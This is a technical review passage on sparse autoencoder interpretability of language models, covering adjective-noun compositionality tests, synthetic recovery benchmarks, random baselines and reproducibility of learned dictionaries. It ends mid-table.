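A paraphrase changes many words at once, so it's hard to say which latents should remain. Adding one adjective gives a clearer prediction. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if a code lists the concepts in a vector, the code for "yellow shovel" should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". When Bolik and colleagues tested this in August 2026, between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents typically disappeared.

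### Artificial data where codes combine

The prediction isn't naive, because it holds for simple artificial data. Bolik and colleagues built vectors by adding up known, nearly perpendicular directions, each present independently with probability 0.2, and trained ReLU autoencoders on them. They then encoded two directions separately and together. If the active sets are $A_i$, $A_j$ and $A_{ij}$, the prediction is

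$$A_{ij} = A_i \cup A_j .$$

With 50 coordinates, the Jaccard overlap between the two sides was typically 0.8 to 1. With 1,000 coordinates, the prediction held even for some autoencoders with fewer latents than directions.

These test vectors are much simpler than the training data. With 100 directions, a test vector contains one or two of them, compared with an average of 20 in a training vector. Real properties also don't occur independently. When features come in regular combinations, an autoencoder may learn the combinations instead of the individual features, as *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports for a network with two hidden dimensions.

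### The experiment with real phrases

For the main experiment, Bolik and colleagues compiled 200 nouns by hand, each with five adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition. They put each noun into the sentence "This is a ___." and then added its adjectives one at a time. They always read the code at the noun, so every comparison is between two codes for the same word. If a noun has several tokens, its active set contains every latent that is active on any of them.

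The lost-latent rate after $k$ adjectives is

$$R_k = \frac{|A_0 \setminus A_k|}{|A_0|},$$

where $A_0$ is the active set for the bare noun. If 100 latents are active for "shovel" and 70 of them are still active for "old yellow shovel", the rate is 30%, however many new latents have appeared.

The language models were five versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, plus GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the Gemma autoencoders, which use JumpReLU. With JumpReLU, a longer phrase can have a longer code.

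Bolik and colleagues point out that TopK autoencoders, such as those for GPT-2, can't meet the prediction. Suppose the code has 32 places and the noun fills them all. If "yellow" adds eight new latents, eight of the noun's latents must drop out, a loss of 25% even if the language model combines the two words perfectly.

### How much of the noun's code disappears

With one adjective, the loss grew with depth and levelled off at around 50% in the later layers. Using five adjectives added roughly another 20 percentage points. Both patterns appeared across the models. When the researchers compared each phrase with the one before it, the largest loss usually came from the first adjective.

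Part of that first loss may reflect a real change in the noun's context. In "This is a shovel", the noun follows an article, and in "This is a yellow shovel" it follows an adjective. A latent for nouns that come straight after "a" should switch off when the first adjective is added, and stay off as more are added. Bolik and colleagues suggest more generally that the first adjective changes the model's representation the most.

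Like Jaccard overlap, the rate doesn't depend on the weights, so it doesn't show whether "yellow shovel" loses the main latents for a shovel or mostly weak ones, as in the paraphrase experiments.

### Near zero, and active earlier

To find out how latents disappear, Bolik and colleagues looked at their scores before thresholding. They call a score near zero if its absolute value is at most the latent's threshold, and negative if it is below that range. With a threshold of 0.40, for example, a score of −0.10 is near zero and a score of −0.60 is negative. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier in the computation had scores near zero at the noun, and only a few had negative scores. So the longer phrase mostly removed the evidence for these latents instead of adding evidence against them.

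But "near zero" could mean a score of 0.39, which narrowly misses the threshold, or a score of 0, which means there is no sign of the latent. In the first case the cutoff would be fragile, and in the second the vector would really have changed.

Two models didn't fit the pattern, possibly because of their autoencoders' design. Mistral's autoencoder uses ReLU, which has no learned threshold, so the researchers set the limit at 0.1. An inactive latent then counts as near zero only if its score is between −0.1 and 0, and almost all of Mistral's lost latents were negative. In GPT-2, neither category covered many of the lost latents, probably because many still scored above 0.1 but other latents scored higher.

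Bolik and colleagues also checked whether the lost latents had been active in earlier layers for the same longer phrase. They took the autoencoder from the layer where a latent was missing and applied it to the vectors from all earlier layers. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, they found roughly 60% of the lost latents this way, usually on the noun itself. In Llama, they found about 40% at every depth. The researchers conclude that the model still uses many of the latents that are missing from the code at one layer.

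That conclusion goes further than the evidence. McDougall and colleagues report that the typical length of the vectors can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so an autoencoder trained on one layer may not work properly on another. The 60% also has no baseline, such as the share of randomly chosen latents that were active at some earlier point. And a latent that was active in layer 5 may not affect anything the model does after layer 12. Showing that it does would require changing the latent and observing the output.

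### Interference between overlapping directions

One possible cause is that the adjective's direction overlaps with the directions of the noun's latents. Suppose a latent for tools has a score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40, and the phrase adds a direction for "yellow" with a weight of 2. If that direction has an inner product of −0.06 with the tool latent's encoder weights, the score falls to 0.38 and the latent switches off, even though the vector still contains everything it contained before.

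Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding randomly chosen dictionary vectors to the noun's activation. In the Gemma models, adding them with positive weights caused losses as large as those from real adjectives in some layers, but these were mainly early and middle layers, and the losses from real adjectives grow with depth. In the other models, the simulation caused high losses with positive, negative and mixed weights, even though real adjectives had similar effects in all the models. They conclude that interference may contribute but can't be the main explanation.

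Interference remains a serious candidate, though, because the simulation doesn't closely resemble adding an adjective. The added vector was as long as the activation, which turns the activation by 45 degrees if the two are perpendicular. It also combined up to 2,000 dictionary vectors, whereas even the least sparse Gemma codes have only about 60 to 150 active latents. With 1,500 positive weights, the sum can easily point towards the average of the dictionary vectors. If that average has a length of just 0.03, its direction accounts for about half of the sum's squared length. A closer test would add only the latents that "yellow" activates, at their usual weights.

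### Absorption of general latents by specific ones

In absorption, a specific latent is active in place of a general one and also represents the general feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a clear case in Gemma 2 2B. One latent is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" is active instead, and its dictionary vector includes some of the starts-with-S direction. Switching off the "short" latent had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the starts-with-S component from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

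Training for sparsity favors this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, both present with strength 1. Separate latents need two active entries with a total weight of 2. A single latent that points along their sum reconstructs the vector equally well with one entry of weight $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The general "starts with S" latent then has to stay off for "short", so its label is wrong for that word.

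An adjective could have the same effect. For example, a latent for coloured objects could replace a latent for objects in general. The noun's latent would disappear from the code, but the coloured-object latent would still encode its content.

Bolik and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the loss, because the Gemma autoencoders should be less prone to it but lost latents in much the same way as the others. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that their training used a version of the Matryoshka method, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues developed partly to prevent absorption (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*). The method trains nested dictionaries, so a small group of latents has to reconstruct the vector without the rest. If a general latent in that group switched off for "short", no specific latent outside the group could make up for it.

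This evidence is indirect. The autoencoders without Matryoshka training belong to other language models, so the comparison changes both the model and the training method. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds that Matryoshka training reduces absorption without eliminating it, but increases hedging, in which a dictionary that is too small mixes correlated features in one latent. A direct test, following Chanin and colleagues, would check whether the latents that appear with "yellow" contain the directions of those that disappear.

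### The noun's vector changes too

The language model processes "yellow" before "shovel", and its attention layers can copy information from one token to the next, so the dense vector at "shovel" is different in the two sentences. Bolik and colleagues keep the word and the sentence template fixed but don't report how far the vector moves. As with the paraphrases, a lost latent may therefore reflect a real change in the vector.

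The loss grows with depth, which fits a real change, since later layers have had more chances to mix in the context. Mei and Ma also found that changes in context affect codes in a repeatable way. They selected latents that responded consistently to several versions of a change to a prompt, such as different irrelevant sentences. On new versions, these latents moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for latents chosen at random from the same strongly responding pool. Random jitter at a threshold wouldn't produce such a consistent response.

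It can also be useful for a model to represent a noun differently after an adjective, because adjectives affect nouns' meanings in different ways. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) gives examples. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal, and an alleged thief may not be a thief. In the paper's experiments, linear classifiers could detect some of these relations in the models' internal vectors, usually best in the middle layers. The shovel phrases don't include words like "alleged", but they do include sizes, and what counts as small depends on the noun.

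Dense vectors can still combine fairly simply. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025), the embedding of "red" plus the embedding of "ball" came closer to "red ball" than either word did alone, for text embedding models from Google and Mistral. But adding two vectors doesn't guarantee that the result's active set is the union of theirs. If an embedding always has length 1 and gives equal weight to two perpendicular parts, each part shrinks to 0.71 of its original strength. A latent's score of 0.50 would then fall to about 0.35, below a threshold of 0.40, even without interference or absorption.

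Training a linear classifier to detect shovels, or tools, from the dense vector would help tell the explanations apart. If the classifier still worked on "yellow shovel" when the matching latents were no longer active, the problem would be in the autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues had this kind of evidence for "short", since they could still recover its first letter from the vector with a linear classifier.

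When the vector stays the same, latents behave somewhat like separate parts. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* removed random subsets of the 16 strongest latents from an activation and predicted the effect on the output by adding up the latents' individual effects. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the sum left about 2% of the variation unexplained, compared with 12% for randomly rotated directions in the same space. The latents did better than the rotated directions in all 18 combinations of model and task. This supports a modest version of the bag of concepts, in which the parts of one code have roughly additive effects, but it doesn't mean that the same parts will be there when the context changes.

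### Active sets as a measure of similarity

If active sets were lists of human concepts, their overlap should match human judgments of similarity better than dense vectors do. Bolik and colleagues tested this with data from *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), which digitised classic psychology studies covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. Participants in those studies also rated how typical each item was of its category. For example, a robin counts as a more typical bird than a penguin.

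The researchers clustered the items twice, by the cosine similarity of their dense vectors and by the Jaccard overlap of their active sets. They then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, with 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. These are the scores at the best layer:

| Model | Dense vectors | Active sets, range across autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.379–0.463 |
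| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.391–0.470 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.367–0.466 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.357–0.461 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.271–0.444 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.304 | 0.217–0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.295–0.297 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 |

Active sets beat the dense vectors for only 4 of the 35 autoencoders. All four belong to the three largest Gemma models and are among the least sparse.

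For typicality, the overlap between an item and its category name had almost no correlation with the human ratings. Sparse coding may not be the cause, because dense vectors also do badly. Shani and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for most GPT-type models. An autoencoder's only input is the dense vector, so it can't recover a typicality ranking that the vector doesn't contain. The overlap scores followed the dense similarities at the same layer much more closely, though not perfectly.

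Active sets still carry a lot of meaning. Bolik and colleagues took 30,000 short snippets of web text and other documents, and grouped those whose tokens shared many active latents. One group was about political meetings in various cities, one was about Donald Trump, and one consisted of encyclopedia entries listing the meanings of an ambiguous name. In the last group, the overlap was strongest on the names themselves, even though every snippet had a different name. The researchers didn't group the snippets by their dense vectors as well, so it's unclear whether grouping by sparse codes revealed anything that cosine similarity would have missed.

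## Synthetic data where the true code is known

Nobody knows which latents ought to be active for "yellow shovel", so the experiments with paraphrases and adjectives could not show whether a code was correct. With synthetic data, the researcher chooses a dictionary and a sparse code, computes the dense vector from them, and gives the autoencoder only the vector. The researcher can then check whether training found the true dictionary and whether the encoder returns the true code, since a low reconstruction error guarantees neither.

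### Good reconstruction from the wrong dictionary

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features. Each vector was a sum of about 20 features, which occurred independently and had strengths around 1. In the simpler of two settings, all features were equally common. In the harder one, the most common appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The frequencies of latents in real autoencoders have a similar long tail.

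The researchers trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders. Each had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the true numbers in the data. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can differ from one input to the next. The researchers then looked for the dictionary vector closest to each true feature.

In the simpler setting, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a dictionary vector with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. In the harder setting, all four explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%.

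A wrong dictionary can do this well because 3,200 directions are a lot for 100 dimensions. The best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with any given vector, so it captures about an eighth of the squared length. To explain 67% with 20 vectors, a search has to remove only about 5% of the remaining squared length at each step.

In the harder setting, feature frequencies explain most of the result. The most common 8% of features account for 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. The autoencoders found nearly all their features among the common ones. TopK could therefore miss more than half of the features with hardly any increase in squared error, although someone reading the code may be looking for a rare feature.

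Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it strictly limits how many features each vector can use, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's success shows that the simpler data contained enough information to find the features, so the other three failed because of their design or training.

The researchers repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. TopK with 20 active latents explained 89.7% of the variance, and the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest dictionary vector was 0.64. BatchTopK with 100 active latents explained 89.1%, but the similarity was only 0.49. Explained variance therefore doesn't measure how closely a dictionary matches the true features, although with 20 active latents it gave the same ranking of the four designs as the similarity did.

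### Random baselines on real activations

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with ones that they had deliberately handicapped:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary vectors stay random and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the dictionary vectors can turn, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
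- With a frozen encoder, the scoring weights stay random, while the thresholds and the dictionary learn.

If the usual tests measure whether an autoencoder has found real features, full training should win easily. These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 160 active:

| Training | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
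|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept, such as a text's language or sentiment, from one or five latents. Random guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing replaces latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. A fourth test measures how well automatically written labels predict a latent's activity. The score was 0.90 with full training and 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder.

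The abstract's conclusion that the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders is too strong, because it relies on the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across three layers in two language models, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

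Some of the ties in causal editing also mean little. The score averages success at changing the target with success at leaving everything else alone, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version, so the test can barely separate methods at that layer. The tie with the soft-frozen decoder on layer 12 of Gemma is more informative, because full training reached 0.720 there.

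The baselines are also less random than they sound. Labels and probing depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and two of the three baselines have a fully trained encoder. The baseline with a frozen encoder is a stricter test, and only about 30% of its latents had a label score above 0.7.

Even the soft-frozen dictionary can learn a lot. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, which could be the direction of a real feature. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen vector has practically no chance of pointing almost exactly at a given feature, but their calculation doesn't rule out an overlap of 0.6.

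The baselines show that good scores don't prove a dictionary is correct, but they don't show that trained latents are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues go further and call TopK's success on synthetic data an artifact of the simple setup, because frozen versions of TopK also stayed competitive on Gemma. But if the tests can't distinguish a correct dictionary from a wrong one, they can't show that TopK found a wrong one on Gemma.

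Reconstruction error distinguishes trained dictionaries from fixed random ones. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) included a frozen-decoder baseline on AlphaEarth and Tessera, two sets of satellite data embeddings. The trained autoencoders reconstructed both sets better than every baseline, at every number of active latents tested.

### Raising the overlap

In random dictionaries like these, most overlaps are small. Chaudhry and colleagues tested what happens when they are large, using 1,024 dictionary vectors in 256 dimensions. Each vector mixes a random direction $u_j$ of its own with a direction $v$ that all of them share:

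$$d_j = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho}\;u_j + \sqrt{\rho}\;v}{\lVert \sqrt{1-\rho}\;u_j + \sqrt{\rho}\;v \rVert}.$$

The parameter $\rho$ is roughly the overlap between any two dictionary vectors, and the researchers raised it in steps from 0 to 0.9. Every input is a sum of exactly 16 dictionary vectors with weights between 1 and 3.

They mainly counted dead latents, which stay inactive over a long stretch of training, and called the problem feature starvation. At an overlap of 0, every method worked reasonably well, though TopK had some dead latents. At 0.9, 97.7% of TopK's latents were dead with 16 active per input, and 96.5% with 32. Their method, the adaptive elastic net, had about 41% dead in both cases. Plain L1 autoencoders swung between dense codes and nearly empty ones as the penalty changed. An L1 penalty that adapts to each latent but has no squared term left fewer than two latents active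 per input in most settings.

With 97.7% of its latents dead, TopK selected 16 latents from only about 24. The researchers trained it without the extra loss that usually revives dead latents, because they wanted to compare the methods without such aids. TopK might do better when trained the usual way.

Both methods seem to have reconstructed the data poorly with 16 active latents. TopK explained 47% of the variance and the adaptive elastic net 51%, while a single latent along the shared direction would explain about 41%. Chaudhry and colleagues knew the true dictionary vectors but don't report how many either method found, so some latents that aren't dead may still not match any of them.

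The high overlap mainly made the dictionary hard to learn. The true codes are not especially unstable. If every pair of 16 dictionary vectors overlaps by 0.9, the smallest singular value of the set is $\sqrt{1-0.9} = 0.32$, the same as for two such vectors. An exact code on those vectors therefore moves at most 3.2 times as far as the input.

### What a squared penalty guarantees

The elastic net is a standard method from statistics that combines an L1 penalty with a squared one. In the adaptive version, the objective for one input is

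$$\tfrac12 \lVert x - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i |z_i| + \lambda_2 \lVert z \rVert^2 ,$$

where $w_i$ is a penalty weight for each latent, based on its average activity.

The squared term makes the best code unique. Suppose the dictionary contains the same vector twice, and a total weight of 0.9 is split between the two copies. If $w_i$ is the same for both, the L1 penalty is the same for every split. The sum of squares is 0.81 when one copy has all the weight and 0.405 when each has half, so the equal split is the only optimum. In general, the squared term adds a curvature of $2\lambda_2$ in every direction, and an objective that curves upwards in every direction has only one minimum.

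It also limits how fast the code can change. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between two inputs and $\Delta z$ the difference between their optimal codes. Comparing the conditions for the two optima gives

$$\lVert D\Delta z\rVert^2 + 2\lambda_2 \lVert \Delta z\rVert^2 \le \lVert \Delta x\rVert\,\lVert D\Delta z\rVert .$$

For any number $b$, $\lVert\Delta x\rVert\, b - b^2$ is at most $\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2/4$. Setting $b = \lVert D\Delta z\rVert$ leads to the bound that Chaudhry and colleagues state:

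$$\lVert \Delta z\rVert \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\lambda_2}}\,\lVert \Delta x\rVert .$$

The bound is correct, and no smaller constant would work for every dictionary. This objective halves the squared error, so the squared penalty in the two-vector example corresponds to $\lambda_2 = 0.05$. The bound is then 1.58, and the code actually moved 1.49 times as far as the input. For Llama 3.1 8B, though, the researchers set $\lambda_2$ to 0.0001, which lets the code move up to 35 times as far as the input.

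The guarantee covers only the ideal code, with the dictionary and the penalty weights held fixed. The trained encoder applies one linear map and a ReLU instead of solving this minimisation, and the largest singular value of its weights limits how much it can enlarge the difference between two inputs. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that a smoother target is easier for such an encoder to learn, which is plausible, but they don't measure how much the trained codes change when the input changes.

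Their explanation for the drop in dead latents, that the method penalises highly active latents more, also contradicts their formula for $w_i$, which gives those latents a smaller penalty. The squared term is a more likely cause, since it spreads weight over similar latents instead of concentrating it on one.

That spreading costs sparsity. On activations from Pythia-70M, the plain elastic net, without the adaptive weights, had more than 200 active latents per input. The adaptive version kept the codes sparse but usually reconstructed less accurately than TopK. In this table, AEN is the adaptive elastic net:

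| Data | Active latents | Unexplained, TopK | Unexplained, AEN | Dead, TopK | Dead, AEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, overlap 0.9 | about 16 | 53% | 49% | 98% | 41% |
| Pythia-70M | about 32 | 24% | 28% | 14% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 32 | 50% | 80% | 88% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 128 | 34% | 53% | 80% | 39% |

A loss of four percentage points on Pythia may be worth it for a dictionary with hardly any dead latents. On Llama, a code that leaves 80% of the variance unexplained is a poor explanation however many latents are alive. The adaptive elastic net also doesn't always reduce the number of dead latents. With about 16 active latents on Pythia, 6.6% of its latents were dead, compared with 2.3% for TopK.

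### The right dictionary with the wrong code

*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Marco Fumero presented at an ICLR workshop in April 2026, mainly argues that even exact reconstruction with the correct dictionary doesn't guarantee the correct code.

In the worked example, the input at 18 degrees had two exact codes once the dictionary included a third vector. If one is the true code and the encoder returns the other, the code is off by 0.73 even though the dictionary is correct and the reconstruction error is zero.

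The analysis bounds the error in the code from both sides. The upper bound reflects overlap and sparsity. The lower bound reflects instability when the encoder and the decoder act in turn. A short derivation gives simple bounds of both kinds. Let $z^*$ be the true code, so that $x = Dz^*$, and let $\hat z = E(x)$ be the code that the encoder $E$ returns. If the decoder has the correct dictionary and no offset, then

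$$\frac{\lVert E(\hat x) - \hat z \rVert}{L} \;\le\; \lVert \hat z - z^* \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\lVert x - \hat x \rVert}{\sigma}.$$

The $\sigma$ on the right is the smallest singular value from the inequality in the worked example. It is zero in the three-vector case, so the upper bound gives no guarantee there.

On the left, $L$ is the largest factor by which decoding and then re-encoding can multiply the distance between two codes. Decoding and re-encoding turns $z^*$ into $\hat z$, and $\hat z$ into $E(\hat x)$, so if $\hat z$ and $E(\hat x)$ are far apart, $z^*$ and $\hat z$ can't be very close. The argument needs a finite $L$, so it works for ReLU encoders but not for TopK or JumpReLU, whose codes can change discontinuously.

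For example, take two dictionary vectors with an overlap of 0.8, a true code of (1, 0), and an encoder that scores each dictionary vector by its inner product with the input. The encoder returns (1, 0.8), and re-encoding the reconstruction gives (1.64, 1.6). The error in the code is 0.8, which lies between the lower bound of 0.57 and the upper bound of 1.79.

Fumero's remedy is a self-consistency penalty on the latents, which researchers can add to existing autoencoders without changing their design. The simplest such penalty would be $\lVert E(\hat x) - E(x)\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the code of the reconstruction and the code of the original. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the paper's penalty reportedly consistently improved the recovery of the true latents. But the simple version can't correct every error, because when the reconstruction is exact, $\hat x$ equals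 $x$ and the two codes agree even if both are wrong.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) found the same gap in practice. Even when an autoencoder had learned most of the true dictionary, its encoder didn't fully recover the true weights. Keeping the dictionary fixed and solving for the best weights of each input separately improved them, but helped much less when the dictionary was poor. The paper's method, ConSDL, therefore solves for each input's code during training as well, which takes extra computation for every input. It recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings.

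### How far the data resemble activations

Real activations may not behave like these synthetic vectors. Nelson and colleagues' autoencoders agreed almost perfectly across training runs on synthetic data, but much less on activations from Pythia-160M. The synthetic vectors in the experiments above are exact sparse sums, but the error left by autoencoders trained on Gemma's activations may include parts that no sparse code describes well.

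The features in Korznikov and colleagues' main experiment also occur independently. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make the task harder. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) supports this for one important kind of correlation. Dorrell derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under the L1 objective. Independent sparse features meet the condition on how features may relate, however much they overlap. Nested features do not, because no latent in an optimal dictionary is active only when another is.

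Suppose a language model has one feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) and another for letters within base64. The second occurs only together with the first, so the true code isn't an optimum of the objective. Better training would then move the learned code away from the true one, towards separate latents for letters in base64 and digits in base64. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* similarly concludes that the objective itself can reward merging and splitting features, even with unlimited data.

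The true dictionary also fails Dorrell's condition in Chaudhry and colleagues' data at an overlap of 0.9. Every input contains exactly 16 features, so the features aren't independent. The condition requires that, for each feature, some weighted average of the codes in which that feature is off gives every other feature about a tenth of its usual weight. The weights in a code add up to 32 on average, so the weights in this averaged code would have to add up to about 3.2. But every code has 16 weights of at least 1, so the weights in any averaged code add up to at least 16. The true dictionary is therefore not an optimum of the L1 objective for these data, and better training alone wouldn't lead an L1 method to it. In a theoretical analysis, Cui, Zhang and colleagues' *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* also finds that standard autoencoders generally shrink or lose true features unless those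 features are extremely sparse.

In synthetic experiments, researchers can also set the autoencoder's number of active latents to the correct value, which nobody knows for a language model. *Sparse but Wrong* concludes that most commonly used autoencoders use too few active latents. On SynthSAEBench, increasing the number of active latents in a TopK autoencoder from 20 to 100 raised the average similarity between true features and their closest dictionary vectors from 0.64 to 0.83.

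## The same vector under two separately trained dictionaries

For a real language model, nobody has the true dictionary to compare with, but researchers can train the same autoencoder twice, changing only the random starting weights, and check whether the two dictionaries agree. Where they disagree, the same dense vector gets two different lists of active latents, and the reconstruction errors may be too similar to show which list is better.

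### Matching latents between runs

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run has no connection to latent 12 in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the latents of two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method. It gives each latent exactly one partner in the other autoencoder and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They did this once for the dictionary vectors and once for the encoder's scoring weights. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner both times and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. They call the other latents orphans.

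On an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents shared only 42% of them, even though both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Adding more runs increased the number of latents with a match, but slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given run still had no match in any of the other eight.

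Many orphans have good labels. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well the label predicts the latent's activity. Its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. On average, though, latents that appeared in more runs had better labels.

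The overlap between separately trained dictionaries fell as the dictionary size or the number of active latents grew, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

### Why another group found high agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper that first appeared in May 2025, argue that high agreement is attainable with the right architecture and training. Their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity of the matched dictionary vectors. For two dictionaries of $n$ vectors of length 1, it is

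$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)} \big|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M's residual stream reached 0.80. Two random dictionaries of that size would score roughly 0.14.

The average similarity can be 0.80 even when a low share of the pairs match closely. If a third of the pairs were identical and the rest had a similarity just under 0.7, the average would be about 0.80. The actual dictionaries agreed better than that, since 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. But the measure also ignores the encoder, and Paulo and Belrose required the encoder to match too.

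Song and colleagues also trained their autoencoders with half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose used on Pythia, which should raise the overlap, and on a sixteenth of the data, which should lower it. They tried several settings for each design and kept the one with the highest agreement, so their 0.80 is closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to what an ordinary autoencoder would give.

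The average also combines very different values for rare and common latents. Similarity was 0.51 for latents active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for those active more than 26,700 times. Someone searching for an unusual concept would depend on the rarer, less reliable latents.

Song and colleagues use a theorem about exact sparse codes to explain the agreement. If two dictionaries both reproduce a suitable collection of vectors exactly, with at most $k$ active entries each, and neither dictionary allows two such codes for the same vector, the dictionaries must be the same up to order and scale. The theorem uses a collection of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ vectors, which is about $10^{200}$ for 16,384 latents with 32 active. It also assumes exact reconstruction, which real autoencoders don't achieve. The theorem therefore shows that a sparse dictionary can be unique in principle, but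 it can't account for the 0.80.

### Reconstruction settles first

Low reconstruction error does not show that a dictionary has settled. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained TopK autoencoders on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. Reviving inactive latents during training produced agreement of 0.888 at epoch 10, but agreement later fell below that of ordinary training, so a single early measurement would have been misleading.

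*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in short training runs on stored activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while agreement between the vectors of separately trained dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training increased this agreement, but agreement on when the latents were active lagged behind.

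*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* applies Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to autoencoders trained on different amounts of data. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the reference autoencoder was trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, 2% of latents matched the reference, rising to 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. At 25 million tokens, loss recovered was already very close to the reference's.

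Even after 5 million tokens, matching latents by their encoder vectors or by their dictionary vectors gave the same partner for two thirds of them. But a partner can be a poor match. In one pair of ReLU latents with moderate similarity, one was labeled as medical topics such as cancer and the other as mathematical expressions and code.

These percentages may overstate how much dictionaries trained from different seeds agree. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both autoencoders. This is very unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of latents, so the runs probably started from the same random weights.

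### Latents that don't reappear

Comparing only two runs can't show whether an unmatched latent is one that training rarely produces or a common one that happened to be absent from the second run. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 latents, 64 active at a time. A latent's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 runs that contain a dictionary vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

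On average, latents reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The matching rule is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder and lets several latents match the same one.

The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

| Autoencoder | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
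|---|---|---|---|---|
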